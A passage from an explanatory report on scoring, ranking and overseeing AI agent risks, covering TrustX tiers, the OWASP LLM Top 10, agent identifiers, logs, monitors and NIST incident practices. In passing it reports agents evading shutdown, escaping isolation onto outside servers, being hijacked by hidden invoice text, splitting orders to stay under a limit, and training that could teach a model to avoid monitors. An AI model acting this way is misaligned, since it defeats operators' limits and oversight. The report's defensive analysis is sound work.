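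The evidence is also thinnest for the open tier. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues asked Australian firms and other industry representatives about their practice and found that organisations seldom connect agents on purpose, apart from coding agents that start their own helpers. Several of the failures they describe for the open tier, such as agents that copy themselves and evade shutdown, come from theory and laboratory work. They acknowledge that nobody has yet seen agents take over shared infrastructure at scale.

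A company can also be in a higher tier than it thinks. Reid and colleagues point out that a service built for human customers changes tier when a customer sends an agent instead, but they otherwise treat moving between tiers as the organisation's decision. OpenAI made the most cautious choice available by running every agent in its test itself and intending to keep them off the internet, yet within days its agents were working on another company's servers. An organisation that assigns an agent to the lowest tier should work out what that agent could reach if its isolation failed.

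## How risks are scored and ranked

An organisation with forty agents can't review all of them equally closely. It has to decide which agents need the most checking and which harms to deal with first, and most methods for deciding start from the same formula:

risk = likelihood × severity.

If the invoice agent has a 1% chance each year of wrongly paying out £100,000, the expected loss is £1,000 a year. A 50% chance of wrongly paying out £2,000 gives the same expected loss. A small company could absorb the £2,000 but might go bankrupt over the £100,000, so even with accurate figures it has to decide how much extra weight to give a very bad outcome.

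Accurate figures are rare, so a common shortcut is to score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. This can distort the ranking. Suppose each step in severity means ten times the loss, from £100 at 1 to £1 million at 5, and each step in likelihood means ten times the chance, from 0.01% a year at 1 to near certainty at 5.

| Likelihood | Severity | Expected loss | Scores multiplied | Scores added |
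|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (near certain) | 1 (£100) | £100 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 (1%) | 3 (£10,000) | £100 | 9 | 6 |
| 1 (0.01%) | 5 (£1 million) | £100 | 5 | 6 |

All three risks have the same expected loss, but multiplying their scores ranks the middle one far above the others. Adding the scores correctly ranks them as equal, because on scales that rise tenfold at each step, adding scores is equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent. If a risk register doesn't define its steps, neither calculation is justified.

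### What agents add to the formula

IMDA, the Singaporean regulator, asks organisations to consider several properties of the agent and its task. They include how much error the task can tolerate, whether the agent can reach sensitive data, whether its actions are reversible and how autonomous it is. These properties don't replace likelihood and severity, but they help an assessor estimate them. For the invoice agent, a rough version would be

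expected yearly loss = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) × *k* × (1 − *r*),

where *N* is the number of payments a year, *e* the share that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong payments that the clerk stops, *k* the average size of a wrong payment and *r* the share of the money that the company gets back. Greater autonomy lowers *c*, because fewer people are in a position to stop a mistake. Reversible actions raise *r*. Access to sensitive data adds a further cost to *k* if the agent leaks something. Tolerance for error is not in the formula because it sets the loss that the company is willing to accept.

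Suppose the agent prepares 10,000 payments a year and gets 0.1% of them wrong, at £2,000 each. If the clerk stops 90% of the wrong payments and the company recovers half the money from the rest, it loses £1,000 a year. If the clerk stops only 10%, the company loses £9,000. A score based only on the agent would be the same in both cases, even though the losses differ ninefold.

The formula works better for accidents than for attacks. It treats *e* as a fixed rate, but a fraudster who finds an invoice that works will send it again, so one success makes the next more likely.

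TC260, the Chinese standards committee, grades a system's risk by where people use it, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it, then matches countermeasures to the grade. The setting works much like Singapore's criterion of tolerance for error, since a mistake in a hospital matters more than one in a newsletter. Intelligence is harder to grade, because a more capable agent may make fewer mistakes but can also do more damage when it pursues the wrong goal. Scale is the most useful addition for diffuse harms, because a small bias in an agent used by ten thousand companies can matter more than a large bias in an agent used by one.

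OWASP also has an AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates individual weaknesses that somebody could exploit, whereas IMDA's factors help to rate a whole deployment. An organisation needs both, because a severe weakness in an agent that can only read a public website may be less urgent to fix than a moderate one in an agent that can pay suppliers.

### Twelve dimensions and three tiers

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) sets out a method for sorting an organisation's agents into three tiers, with rules detailed enough for an outsider to check. Liu, Saxena and Asthana all work with the Responsible AI Institute. An assessor scores each agent 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high) on twelve dimensions, such as its reach into other systems and whether its actions are reversible. The scores are averaged with every dimension counting equally, although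 the paper describes a "weighting formula".

The assessor also chooses one of five autonomy levels, named after the role that remains for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An observer can only watch. The tier then follows from these rules:

- Low risk: every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.
- Medium risk: the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5. An agent on the border between low and medium also goes here if its user is a consultant or approver.
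- High risk: any dimension scores 3, or the user is only an observer.

Low-risk agents need documentation, audit logs and basic human oversight. Medium-risk agents also need measures such as a kill switch and closer monitoring. High-risk agents need outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and may need board approval.

Liu and colleagues call the rule about a single 3 the "critical dimension" approach. It prevents several low scores from hiding a high one. In a similar scheme with scores from 1 to 5, an agent might score 2 on eleven dimensions and 5 on reversibility because it can irrevocably transfer the company's entire bank balance. Its average would be (11 × 2 + 5) ÷ 12 = 2.25, which looks low. The 5 should still decide the tier, because low scores for memory or data access don't make the transfer reversible.

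Weighting the dimensions can't fix this. The dimension scored 5 would need two-thirds of the total weight to raise the average to 4 (5*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 4, so *w* = 2/3). Only one dimension could have that much weight, and the other eleven would share the remaining third, so each would have little effect on the average.

Liu and colleagues' sample profiles show the same problem with averages. Their agent for physical machines, a type that includes surgical robots and self-driving vehicles, averages 1.92. Their agent that calls outside software tools averages 2.08, so it would rank as riskier. A decision support system for doctors or banks averages only 1.42, but its score of 3 on data sensitivity puts it in the high tier.

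The scheme by Liu and colleagues uses an average score to separate medium from low risk, but the average never changes an agent's rating. An average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or more, and a single 2 already makes the agent medium risk. The highest score and the autonomy level therefore determine every rating, so an assessor could skip calculating the average.

The drawback of a rule based on the highest score is that every added dimension gives an agent another chance to reach the top tier. If an agent had a 10% chance of scoring 3 on each of twelve unrelated dimensions, it would have a 72% chance of scoring 3 on at least one (1 − 0.9¹²). Real dimensions overlap, so the true effect is smaller, but it is visible in the sample profiles, where four of the seven types of agent are high risk, three are medium and none is low. Even an assistant that answers questions from company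 documents is medium risk, because it remembers the current session and may read internal files.

The rule also doesn't rank agents within a tier. An agent with one 3 and eleven 1s is in the same tier as an agent with twelve 3s, and an organisation with thirty high-risk agents still has to decide which to examine first. Averaging the scores works poorly here too, since it ranks the tool-using agent above the physical agent. Counting the 3s works better because it puts the physical agent first with four, followed by the tool-using agent with two and the decision support system with one.

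### The invoice agent's score

The table below gives the twelve dimensions and a score for the invoice agent on the day the company switched it on, when the clerk still opened every payment.

| Dimension | What scores 1 | What scores 3 | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Nobody oversees it in real time | 1 |
| Decision scope | One task | The whole enterprise | 1 |
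| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Continuous feedback loops | 2 |
| Action authority | Reading or advising | Executing transactions | 2 |
| System reach | One internal system | Outside systems | 2 |
| Blast radius | One user | The enterprise or the public | 2 |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory | 1 |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Irreversible or cascading | 2 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Directs fleets of agents | 1 |
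| Data sensitivity | Public data | Regulated or most valuable data | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | None | Across sessions, or by inference | 1 |
| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several tools or outside paths | 1 |

The agent's total score is 18 and its average is 1.5, so it is medium risk. It scores 2 for action authority because it prepares payments but the clerk sends them.

By summer the clerk was approving each batch with one click, so the agent was in effect executing transactions, which scores 3. Its autonomy score had risen to 2 because the clerk could intervene but didn't check each action. The average rises only to 1.67, but the single 3 makes the agent high risk. The rule against averaging works well here, provided somebody scores the agent again.

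Liu and colleagues admit that a score describes risk only at the time of the assessment, and they advise organisations to repeat it when an agent's capabilities, tools or deployment context change. Nobody would have had an obvious reason to do so here, because the company had not changed its software or its written procedure. A clerk's growing habit of not reading might count as a change of context, but it doesn't produce a change request. Reassessing on a fixed date would catch the habit sooner than relying on a list of triggers, as long as the assessor watches the clerk at work.

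Scores also depend on how the assessor reads the rubric. Liu and colleagues define transaction agents as able to execute financial or commercial actions, yet their sample transaction agent scores 1 for action authority, the score for an agent that only reads or advises. By the rubric's wording it should score 3, which would move it from medium to high risk. Their separate checklist includes financial transactions, but it affects only which controls they recommend, not the tier. They name subjective scoring as a main limitation and report no test of whether two assessors would give the same agent the same scores.

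A system of several agents gets the tier of its riskiest member. This is sensible if a hijacked agent can misuse the others, but it doesn't cover harms that come only from agents acting together. The retailer's stock and spending agents together produced a stream of orders for $9,999, yet if each were rated medium risk, the pair would be too. Liu and colleagues plan to extend the scheme to such systems.

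### Slow harms

None of the twelve dimensions measures how long a harm would go unnoticed, and scoring each event separately makes harms that build up slowly look small. Suppose an agent overpays a supplier by £50 a week and somebody finds the error after two years. The company has lost £5,200, more than a single £2,000 mistake would cost. An assessor who scores events one at a time compares £50 with £2,000 and ranks the overpayments far below the single mistake.

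The remedy is to score the whole run of events:

total loss = loss per week × weeks until somebody finds it.

At £50 a week, the slow error will have cost more than the one-off £2,000 mistake after 40 weeks, so its rank depends on how often someone checks for it. If the error starts at a random time and an annual audit is certain to find it, it lasts 26 weeks on average and costs £1,300. With quarterly audits it costs about £325, and the one-off mistake is clearly the worse risk.

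On the tenfold scale, the fraudster's £380 invoice is closest to a severity of 1, and the year's total of £19,760 is closest to 3. Two points on this scale represent a hundredfold difference in loss. An incident database would make matters worse, because it would hold at most one entry for the whole fraud.

TrustX comes closest to covering slow harms. Its aggregation dimension scores harm that builds up through accumulation, with the top score for accumulation across sessions. The wording seems to be mainly about information, such as when an agent pieces together a customer's medical history from separate conversations. An assessor who also counted money would have given the invoice agent a 3 from the first day, because every week's payment added to the loss.

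Even when a company counts a whole series of events together, it misses losses spread across many companies. If a common flaw costs each of 1,000 companies £50 a week, the total is £2.6 million a year, but no company's risk register shows more than £2,600. TC260's scale criterion could capture the total if the person grading the risk knew how many companies used the agent. The agent's vendor usually knows this better than its customers do.

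### Votes and incidents

Another way to rank risks is to compare whole categories across many organisations. OWASP (2026) did this for applications built on large language models (LLMs) in its *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, published in early August. The project leaders apply this list to models that work as components inside an application, and refer people to OWASP's separate Top 10 for agents once a model has tools and memory and its actions have consequences. The LLM list still matters for agents because it is a rare public attempt to check expert opinion against a large record of incidents.

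Earlier editions relied only on the judgement of hundreds of practitioners, who voted on which risks mattered most. For 2026 the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and its leaders built software classifiers to sort them. The project's founder, Steve Wilson, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that 6,639 of the incidents (86%) had enough detail. He said this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence the ranking.

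The vote kept 75% of the weight and the incidents got 25%. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the leaders' reason, that one noisy year of data should not overturn the judgement of people who do the work. The resulting order is below.

| Rank in 2026 | Risk | What it covers | Rank in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input that changes the model's behaviour against the developer's intent | 1 |
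| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Leaks of personal, financial or secret data | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Too many functions, permissions or freedoms | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | Compromised outside components | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Tampered training data or models | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use of computing and money | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | Wrong or misleading output that looks credible | 9 |
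| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Leaks of instructions and tool descriptions that users don't see | 7 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the document stores that models search | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Software that acts on model output without checking it | 5 |

The practitioner vote and the incident record gave sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency similar rankings. They differed most on prompt injection and misinformation. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but incident data alone would have dropped it from the list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, and finished seventh, up only two places.

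The weights can decide the ranking, as an invented example shows. Suppose prompt injection scores 10 in the vote and 0 in the incidents, while misinformation scores 1 and 9. If the vote has a weight of 75% and incidents 25%, prompt injection gets 7.5 points and misinformation gets 3. The two would tie at equal weights, and any incident weight above 50% would reverse the order. The project leaders explained their choice of weights, but no data could show that 25% was the right weight for incidents.

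The voters' low opinion of misinformation may be partly out of date. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) notes that the 2025 entry treated misinformation mostly as a matter of people trusting fluent text. Now a model's answer may trigger a tool or instruct another agent. Invicti, which sells security testing, gives the example of a coding assistant that invents a serious vulnerability and files an urgent ticket, so an engineer wastes three hours looking for it. Such harms are individually minor but frequent, and security specialists who focus on attackers could easily underrate them.

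The list also ranks risks only relative to one another. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth while its definition grew to cover more kinds of failure. Advait Patel, a security engineer who spoke to ReversingLabs, attributed the fall to other risks becoming more urgent, not to any improvement in safety. A drop in rank alone is therefore not a reason to cut spending on a risk.

### Whether good defence hides attacks

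OWASP's leaders explain the low count for prompt injection as a "defense effect". Teams work hard to block these attacks, so few successful ones reach a public database, and the record understates the danger. This could well be true, but the count alone can't establish it. Roughly,

recorded incidents = attempts × share that succeed × share that somebody reports under that heading.

Incident counts alone do not show whether defences are strong against a common attack or weak against a rare one. If 1% of 10,000 attempts succeed, there are 100 incidents to report, the same number as if 10% of 1,000 attempts succeed. Explaining a low count by strong defences also means that incident counts cannot disprove the top ranking, since both high and low counts are taken to confirm it.

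The record may undercount prompt injection for reasons unrelated to defence. Infosecurity Magazine describes it as a route to other harms, including disclosure of sensitive information. If a planted instruction makes a model leak customer records, the report may describe only the leak, and a classifier would probably put it under disclosure. Vulnerability databases also suit flaws that a vendor can fix in a particular product. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that prompt injection is architectural, because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. A weakness that nearly every product shares and no patch removes may produce few separate entries.

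If defences keep one kind of failure out of the incident record, they should do the same for others. Yet sensitive information disclosure ranks high in that record, even though companies spend heavily on preventing data leaks. One possible reason is that leaks have many causes, including ordinary mistakes by staff, so blocking attackers removes only some of them.

Another difficulty is that Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, many injections probably succeed, and the low count can't come from models resisting them. It could still come from permissions and isolation, if a successful injection reaches nothing worth stealing and so causes nothing to report. That version of the defence effect is plausible, but it would be little evidence of how well anyone detects the attacks.

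Logs of blocked attempts would be better evidence, but companies rarely publish them. If defences explain the low count, those logs should show many attempts, and organisations with weak defences should suffer more successful injections than similar organisations with strong ones. Controlled tests could also measure how often the same attacks succeed with each protection switched off. Until somebody publishes such comparisons, the low count is compatible with the top ranking but doesn't support it.

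Voters and incident records may disagree largely because they reflect different kinds of risk. Risk managers distinguish inherent risk, the danger before any controls, from residual risk, the danger that remains after them. Voters who put prompt injection first may have had its inherent risk in mind, while incidents reflect some of the residual risk. An organisation should look at residual risk when it decides where to spend next, and at inherent risk when it considers removing a control, because that control may be what keeps the residual risk low.

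### Judgement, incidents or the worst outcome

Unlike incident records, expert judgement can rank a harm before it happens. Experts can account for a new model or a change in attackers' methods without waiting for a year of reports. But they pay most attention to the risks they work on, and many sell protection against them. In OWASP's press release about the list, Michael Bargury of the security vendor Zenity says that excessive agency's third-place ranking shows enterprises where to start. The incidents support him and he may be right, but his company would benefit from this advice even if he were wrong.

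Incident records correct the experts' blind spots, as they did with misinformation. They are most useful for frequent harms that people notice quickly, such as duplicate payments, and least useful for slow harms and rare disasters. For rare disasters, the absence of recorded cases may mean only that the disaster hasn't happened yet.

Ranking by the worst outcome protects an organisation from losses it could not survive. It works without an exact probability, which nobody has for a new kind of agent, but it needs a limit on what counts as possible, because people can imagine a way for almost any agent with internet access to cause a catastrophe. Liu and colleagues consider the objection that their rule is too restrictive and could discourage useful products. They mention ambient voice technology in Britain's National Health Service, which listens to consultations and drafts the notes. It went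 into use despite its high-risk features, and they credit it with large gains in efficiency.

They reply that early warning helps innovation in the long run because it lets developers add protection. That is reasonable for a single product, since high risk in their scheme means stricter controls rather than a ban. It is less convincing for an organisation that puts most of its agents in the top tier, because reviewers with so much to examine will soon start to rush.

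The three methods can each rank the same risks in a different order. Suppose the company with the invoice agent ranks three risks in December, just before the audit uncovers the fraud.

| Risk | Recorded this year | Plausible worst loss | Ranked first by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays an invoice twice | Six cases of about £500 | £5,000 | Incidents |
| Planted text makes the agent pay a fraudster | None | £20,000 a year | A security expert |
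| An attacker changes a large supplier's bank details | None | £400,000, enough to bankrupt the company | Worst outcome |

By then the company has paid the fraudster almost fifty times. The incident record ranks this fraud equal to a risk that has never occurred, although the fraud has cost more than all the duplicate payments together. The security expert is right about the fraud but might have said the same at a company where nobody had planted anything. Ranking by the worst outcome puts the change of bank details first, which is also right, because the company would not get a second chance.

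It seems best for an organisation to start with the worst outcomes and pick out the few losses it could not survive or undo. It can then rank the remaining risks by expected loss, using incident records where people would notice and report the harm, and expert judgement where they wouldn't. An entry with no incidents needs a note on whether anybody has looked for them. For the planted text, looking would have meant opening a sample of old invoices and selecting all the text on the page, which takes a few minutes and makes white letters visible.

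## Which oversight mechanisms address which risks

Once an organisation has ranked its risks, it has to choose oversight mechanisms for each one, meaning any arrangements by which people observe, limit, stop or answer for an agent's actions. In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed three measures for observing agents: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. These measures give information to different parties, which largely determines the risks each one suits.

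### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

An agent identifier is a label that lets other parties know they are dealing with an AI agent, and sometimes which one. When the invoice agent asks the bank to prepare a payment, the deployer could add a line to the request identifying the sender as an AI agent. On an image, the label would be a watermark, which a determined user can often remove. The designer must choose which outputs carry the identifier, who can see it, and whether it identifies a specific agent or only shows that some agent took part. Labeling a purchase is probably more important than labeling a routine web search.

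Chan and colleagues also suggest attaching an agent card, which could list the underlying system's test results and past incidents, the particular agent's goals and permissions, and the people responsible for it. If the public reports a financial scam, a regulator could match the identifier on the transactions to the card and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down. The card could also record whether a user or another agent started the agent. That would help with sub-agents, which the paper offers no other way to detect.

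In real-time monitoring, software checks an agent's actions as they happen and flags, pauses or blocks some of them. The deployer can see all of the agent's inputs and outputs, but a tool provider, such as the bank, sees only the requests that reach its own service. The bank could therefore notice an unusual payment but not the white text that prompted it.

Monitoring doesn't require keeping records. Chan and colleagues compare it to a chat filter that deletes harmful messages without storing the conversation. They also suggest flagging agents that acquire a lot of influence, for instance by spending large sums or starting many sub-agents. The deployer could pause such an agent until its user confirms the action, as banks do when they suspect fraud.

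Monitoring works best for clear rules because harmful actions are rare. Suppose a deployer's agents take a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and a monitor flags 99% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest. The monitor raises 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. A rule such as "no payment above £5,000" produces almost no false alarms, since the software only has to compare two numbers, but an agent can stay just under such a limit, as the retailer's stock agent did with its $9,999 orders.

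Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs for later review, so they can prevent harm only once somebody reads them. The deployer's logs are better for working out why an agent behaved as it did, and the tool provider's logs are better for seeing what it did to the tool. The invoice agent's log would have contained the white text, because the agent read it even though the clerk couldn't see it. An auditor with that log could have traced all 52 payments to their cause within about an hour.

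More than 400 people took part in a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants warned that the usual monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may miss prompt injection and unauthorised actions by agents. They wanted tools that also record an agent's reasoning. Detailed records matter more for agents than for ordinary software because an agent may behave differently the next time, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident.

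### Agents that users run themselves

All three measures are easiest to apply when a deployer runs the agent. Chan and colleagues expected deployers to account for a substantial share of agent activity, because in 2024 they were the only route to the most capable models. If a user instead downloads a model and runs it on their own or rented computers, no deployer attaches an identifier, monitors the agent or keeps a log. A criminal might choose this arrangement for that reason. A developer also can't recall a model's weights once other people have copies.

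The compute provider, which owns the rented hardware, could still notice a large deployment from the resources it uses and ask the customer to prove that visibility measures are in place. This might reveal somebody running thousands of agents, but not somebody running one agent on a home computer.

Tool providers have more leverage, because an agent that can't use any outside service can't do much. Chan and colleagues suggest that a bank could refuse agents without an identifier from a trusted deployer. An agent can avoid this check by using the bank's website as a person would. The bank could then demand proof of human identity for risky actions, but the agent might supply forged or stolen documents.

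An identifier also doesn't establish that an agent has permission. In November 2026 Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, rated governments' existing systems as strong at confirming who the approving person is, partial at establishing on whose behalf the agent acts, and weak at proving that somebody may represent a company. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports that she described confirmation that a specific action is within the agent's authority as still "to be built". A government office can therefore be fairly sure of a citizen's identity but have no good way to check whether she told her agent to cancel her benefits.

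### Privacy and concentrated power

If people delegate much of their lives to agents, records of what agents do become records of what people do. Chan and colleagues point out that agents may be easier to watch than people, because their activity passes through a few deployers. Governments or deployers could misuse this ability to watch people through their agents. A handful of companies also dominate the supply of computing power, so having them monitor their customers would come close to monitoring much of society.

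If tool providers such as banks and shops act as gatekeepers and accept only agents from approved deployers, users will feel pressure to choose those deployers, even ones that log too much or whose agents work badly in the user's language. More dependence on a few companies would also worsen the disempowerment that the same paper lists as a risk.

Chan and colleagues mainly propose collecting and sharing no more information than the risk justifies. A regulator might receive only totals, or records without names. It would have to show a compelling need before learning who a user is. They mention the US commodity trading regulator, which collects identifying information on traders above a certain size. They also suggest requiring identifiers only for dangerous tools, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens. Another suggestion is for an independent non-profit to certify identifiers,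 so that people could run their own agents without an approved deployer.

Identity checks can keep a service available to more users, but they can also reduce those users' privacy. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that somebody had bypassed their safeguards. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. Better identity checks would have spared most users the interruption, but they would also have given Anthropic a list of its users' nationalities and made it easier for the government to exclude some of them.

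The paper does not recommend adopting the measures immediately and calls for more research into their effects. It also acknowledges that visibility isn't enough, since people harmed by agents may know what is happening but have no power to stop it.

### Limits, approvals, rollouts and owners

Other mechanisms, such as least privilege, work even when people can see little of what an agent does. Least privilege means giving an agent only the access and permissions its task needs. The invoice agent had to read invoices and prepare payments, but not decide who counted as an approved supplier. If the payment software had accepted only accounts on a list that people maintained, the payments would have failed even though the white text misled the agent. The same limit would have worked if the agent had simply made a mistake, which is the main advantage of least privilege over methods that depend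 on recognising an attack.

A companion report to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) makes least privilege the first of ten principles for managing agents. The report places least privilege, traceable identity and auditability in the design stage, and interruptibility and human oversight in the operation stage. It makes sense to set the limits before relying on supervision, because permissions still apply when human supervisors get tired.

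A human approval point is a step where the agent must wait for a person's approval. IMDA recommends placing these at high-stakes or irreversible actions and regularly auditing whether they still work, since reviewers who approve everything soon stop reading the requests. At a company that makes 10,000 payments a year, a clerk who had to approve every payment would see about 40 each working day. Requiring approval only for the first payment to each new bank account might reduce that to two a day, which would give the clerk time to phone each supplier. A threshold based on the amount would have missed a £380 invoice.

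In a staged rollout, an organisation starts an agent on a small amount of work and expands its workload as results come in. This limits the damage from early mistakes, but a short trial provides only limited evidence that the agent is reliable. An agent that gets 1% of invoices wrong has about a 5% chance of processing 300 without an error (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). After 300 clean invoices, the organisation can therefore be fairly confident only that the error rate is below 1%, which still allows up to 100 wrong payments per 10,000 invoices. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean invoices. Even a trial of that length would reveal little about how the agent handles fraud unless it included fraudulent invoices.

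Named accountability means a particular person answers for each agent. Glassman recommends a register of agents with a human owner for each, and mentions a World Economic Forum proposal that every agent have a profile of what it may do, under what conditions and with what oversight. An owner doesn't prevent individual errors, but might notice when a check stops working. At the invoice company, nobody was responsible for noticing that the clerk had stopped opening payments. An owner who had to confirm every three months that the checks still worked might have caught it.

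Contracts between companies address some of these risks. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026), advises customers to specify in writing who is the developer and who is the deployer, what oversight the customer may exercise, and who is liable for the agent's actions. These terms wouldn't have stopped the agent that bought a plane ticket for a cheesecake, but they would have made it quicker to settle who pays.

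### Ten practices for incidents

Incident response covers what people do before, during and after a failure. The most detailed guidance for agents that go beyond their instructions is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST published on 16 October with the US National Security Agency and the government's cyber security agency. It uses the term "super intelligence" for the most capable AI systems. Its ten practices are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they may also apply to deployers. They fall into five stages:

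1. Prepare: design and implement technical controls (practice 1), and make the organisation and its staff ready to respond (2). This includes least privilege, network access only to listed addresses, and controls built on the expectation that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses.
2. Detect: monitor for unexpected activity (3), and test and protect the monitors themselves (4). Agents must have no way to interfere with the monitors or the logs.
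3. Respond: collect, keep and analyse evidence (5), and shut down the unwanted activity (6). Staff should also pause similar agents and cancel any credentials the agents obtained.
4. Recover: verify and strengthen containment before any agent resumes work (7). One way is to replay the incident and check that the new controls would have caught it.
5. Report: coordinate with affected parties (8), notify government (9) and share information publicly (10).

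The practices closely fit the Hugging Face break-in, unsurprisingly, since the guidance came out three months after it. Under practice 5, the people who rebuilt OpenAI's crashed service in July would have kept the agents' messages and found out what the messages meant. Under practice 7, they would have checked that agents couldn't set up another message board.

The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains a further difficulty with recovery during training. The developer must not reinforce the behaviour that caused the incident or make future misbehaviour harder to detect. For example, penalising only the misbehaviour that a monitor caught might produce a model that avoids the monitor.

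Shutting down an agent can also be difficult. Participants in NIST's May workshop noted that isolating one machine may not contain an agent with access to several connected services. They recommended containing agents through authorisation instead, so that cancelling an agent's permissions would stop it everywhere at once.

The guidance applies to "SI control incidents", in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. It counts near-misses separately. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so hijacking falls outside the definition. The invoice fraud wouldn't qualify, but the retailer's split orders probably would, because they defeated a check the company clearly wanted.

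The distinction helps with counting incidents and finding their cause, but nobody can apply it in the first hour of an incident. When a live database disappears, staff don't yet know whether the agent followed planted text or acted without such text. A company needs one plan that covers both, and practices 5 and 6 would help in both cases.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance does ask operators to notify anyone whose systems their agents compromised, including parties that were not the final target. But operators can do this only after they notice the incident, and in July the victim noticed first. The guidance partly addresses this by asking organisations to set up channels for outsiders to report incidents to them.

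### Matching mechanisms to risks

This table pairs each risk with the mechanisms that seem best suited to it. It separates hijacking from malicious use and delayed impacts from diffuse ones, and adds uninstructed actions.

| Risk | Mechanisms that address it | Who can act | What stays unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Identity checks; monitoring across sessions and accounts | Developers, deployers, tool providers | Agents that criminals run themselves; work split between providers |
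| Hijacking | Least privilege; approval of unusual actions | Deployers, tool providers | Planted text that leads only to permitted actions |
| Overreliance | A few well-chosen approval points; tests with planted errors; a named owner | The organisation that uses the agent | Errors that no reviewer recognises; skills that nobody tests |
| Delayed impacts | Logs kept for years; baselines; dated checks | Deployers, auditors | Anything that appears after the logs are gone |
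| Diffuse impacts | Identifiers; records pooled across organisations | Regulators, deployers with many customers | Agents without identifiers; effects with no baseline |
| Uninstructed actions | Least privilege; isolation; automatic shutdown; incident response | Developers, deployers | Routes out that nobody knew about |
| Failures between agents | Monitoring of the whole group; staged rollout | Whoever runs all the agents, or the marketplace | Other companies' agents |
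| Sub-agents | Identifiers that link each one to its parent; limits on number and lifespan | Deployers, compute providers | Sub-agents that run on somebody else's system |

The company that runs an agent can do most of the oversight for hijacking and uninstructed actions itself, and it benefits directly because it would suffer much of the loss. For diffuse impacts and failures between different companies' agents, the party with the motive to act usually lacks the information. For example, a rejected applicant can't see twenty companies' selection rates, and each company can see only its own and has little reason to share them.

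Much of what the last column lists as unseen is outside the deployer's systems, comes after the logs have gone, or is held in another company's records, so better monitoring inside one company wouldn't reveal it. The exceptions are mostly cases like overreliance, where the information is available but people don't recognise what it means.

### Whether speed decides the choice

Real-time controls seem to suit uninstructed actions and misuse, which do harm quickly, though the evidence is stronger for uninstructed actions. Delayed and diffuse impacts seem to need records that organisations keep and pool.

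A log can help explain why a coding agent deleted a live database, but preventing the loss requires a control that works before the command runs. The OpenAI agents weren't supposed to reach the internet, so a rule that shut down any agent with an outside connection would have worked without anyone interpreting the agent's intentions. Records would still have helped, because the people who handled the July outage might have recognised what they were looking at if they had known about the messages an internal team noticed in May.

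Misuse often looks harmless when each request is viewed alone. Suppose a provider's monitor flags 5% of a malicious user's requests and 1% of an honest user's. Acting on a single flag would be unfair, because honest users vastly outnumber malicious ones. If the provider instead investigates any account with at least six flags in 200 requests, and the flags are independent, it will investigate about 94% of the malicious accounts and 1.6% of the honest ones.

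If the malicious user spreads the same 200 requests over ten accounts, each account has about a 0.03% chance of reaching six flags, so the user almost certainly escapes. The Yemeni weapons developers split their work between sessions for a similar reason, and a reseller sent requests to a competitor's model after Claude refused them. Stopping such users requires pooling records across sessions, accounts and sometimes companies, as one would expect for diffuse harms.

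Detecting delayed harms doesn't always require long records. A monitor that checked every change to the support agent's memory could have caught the false note about refunds months before it cost any money, because customers aren't authorized to change approval limits. Monitoring many agents' prices together may also reveal coordination while it happens. The hiring agent's bias couldn't be caught as it happens, because each rejection is plausible on its own.

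How much someone has to see to recognise a harm is therefore a better guide to choosing oversight than how fast the harm unfolds. If one action is enough, a real-time control is usually the right choice, even when the damage would come months later. If recognising the harm takes a series of actions, one organisation has to keep records of them. If it takes cases from many organisations, they have to pool them. The expectation holds well for diffuse impacts, fairly well for uninstructed actions, and poorly for more careful kinds of misuse.

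### What organisations report

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a reporting scheme for companies that develop or use advanced AI. The scheme grew out of a code of conduct that the G7 governments launched under Japan's presidency. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) analyses the latest reports from 31 organisations, 26 of which build or deploy agents.

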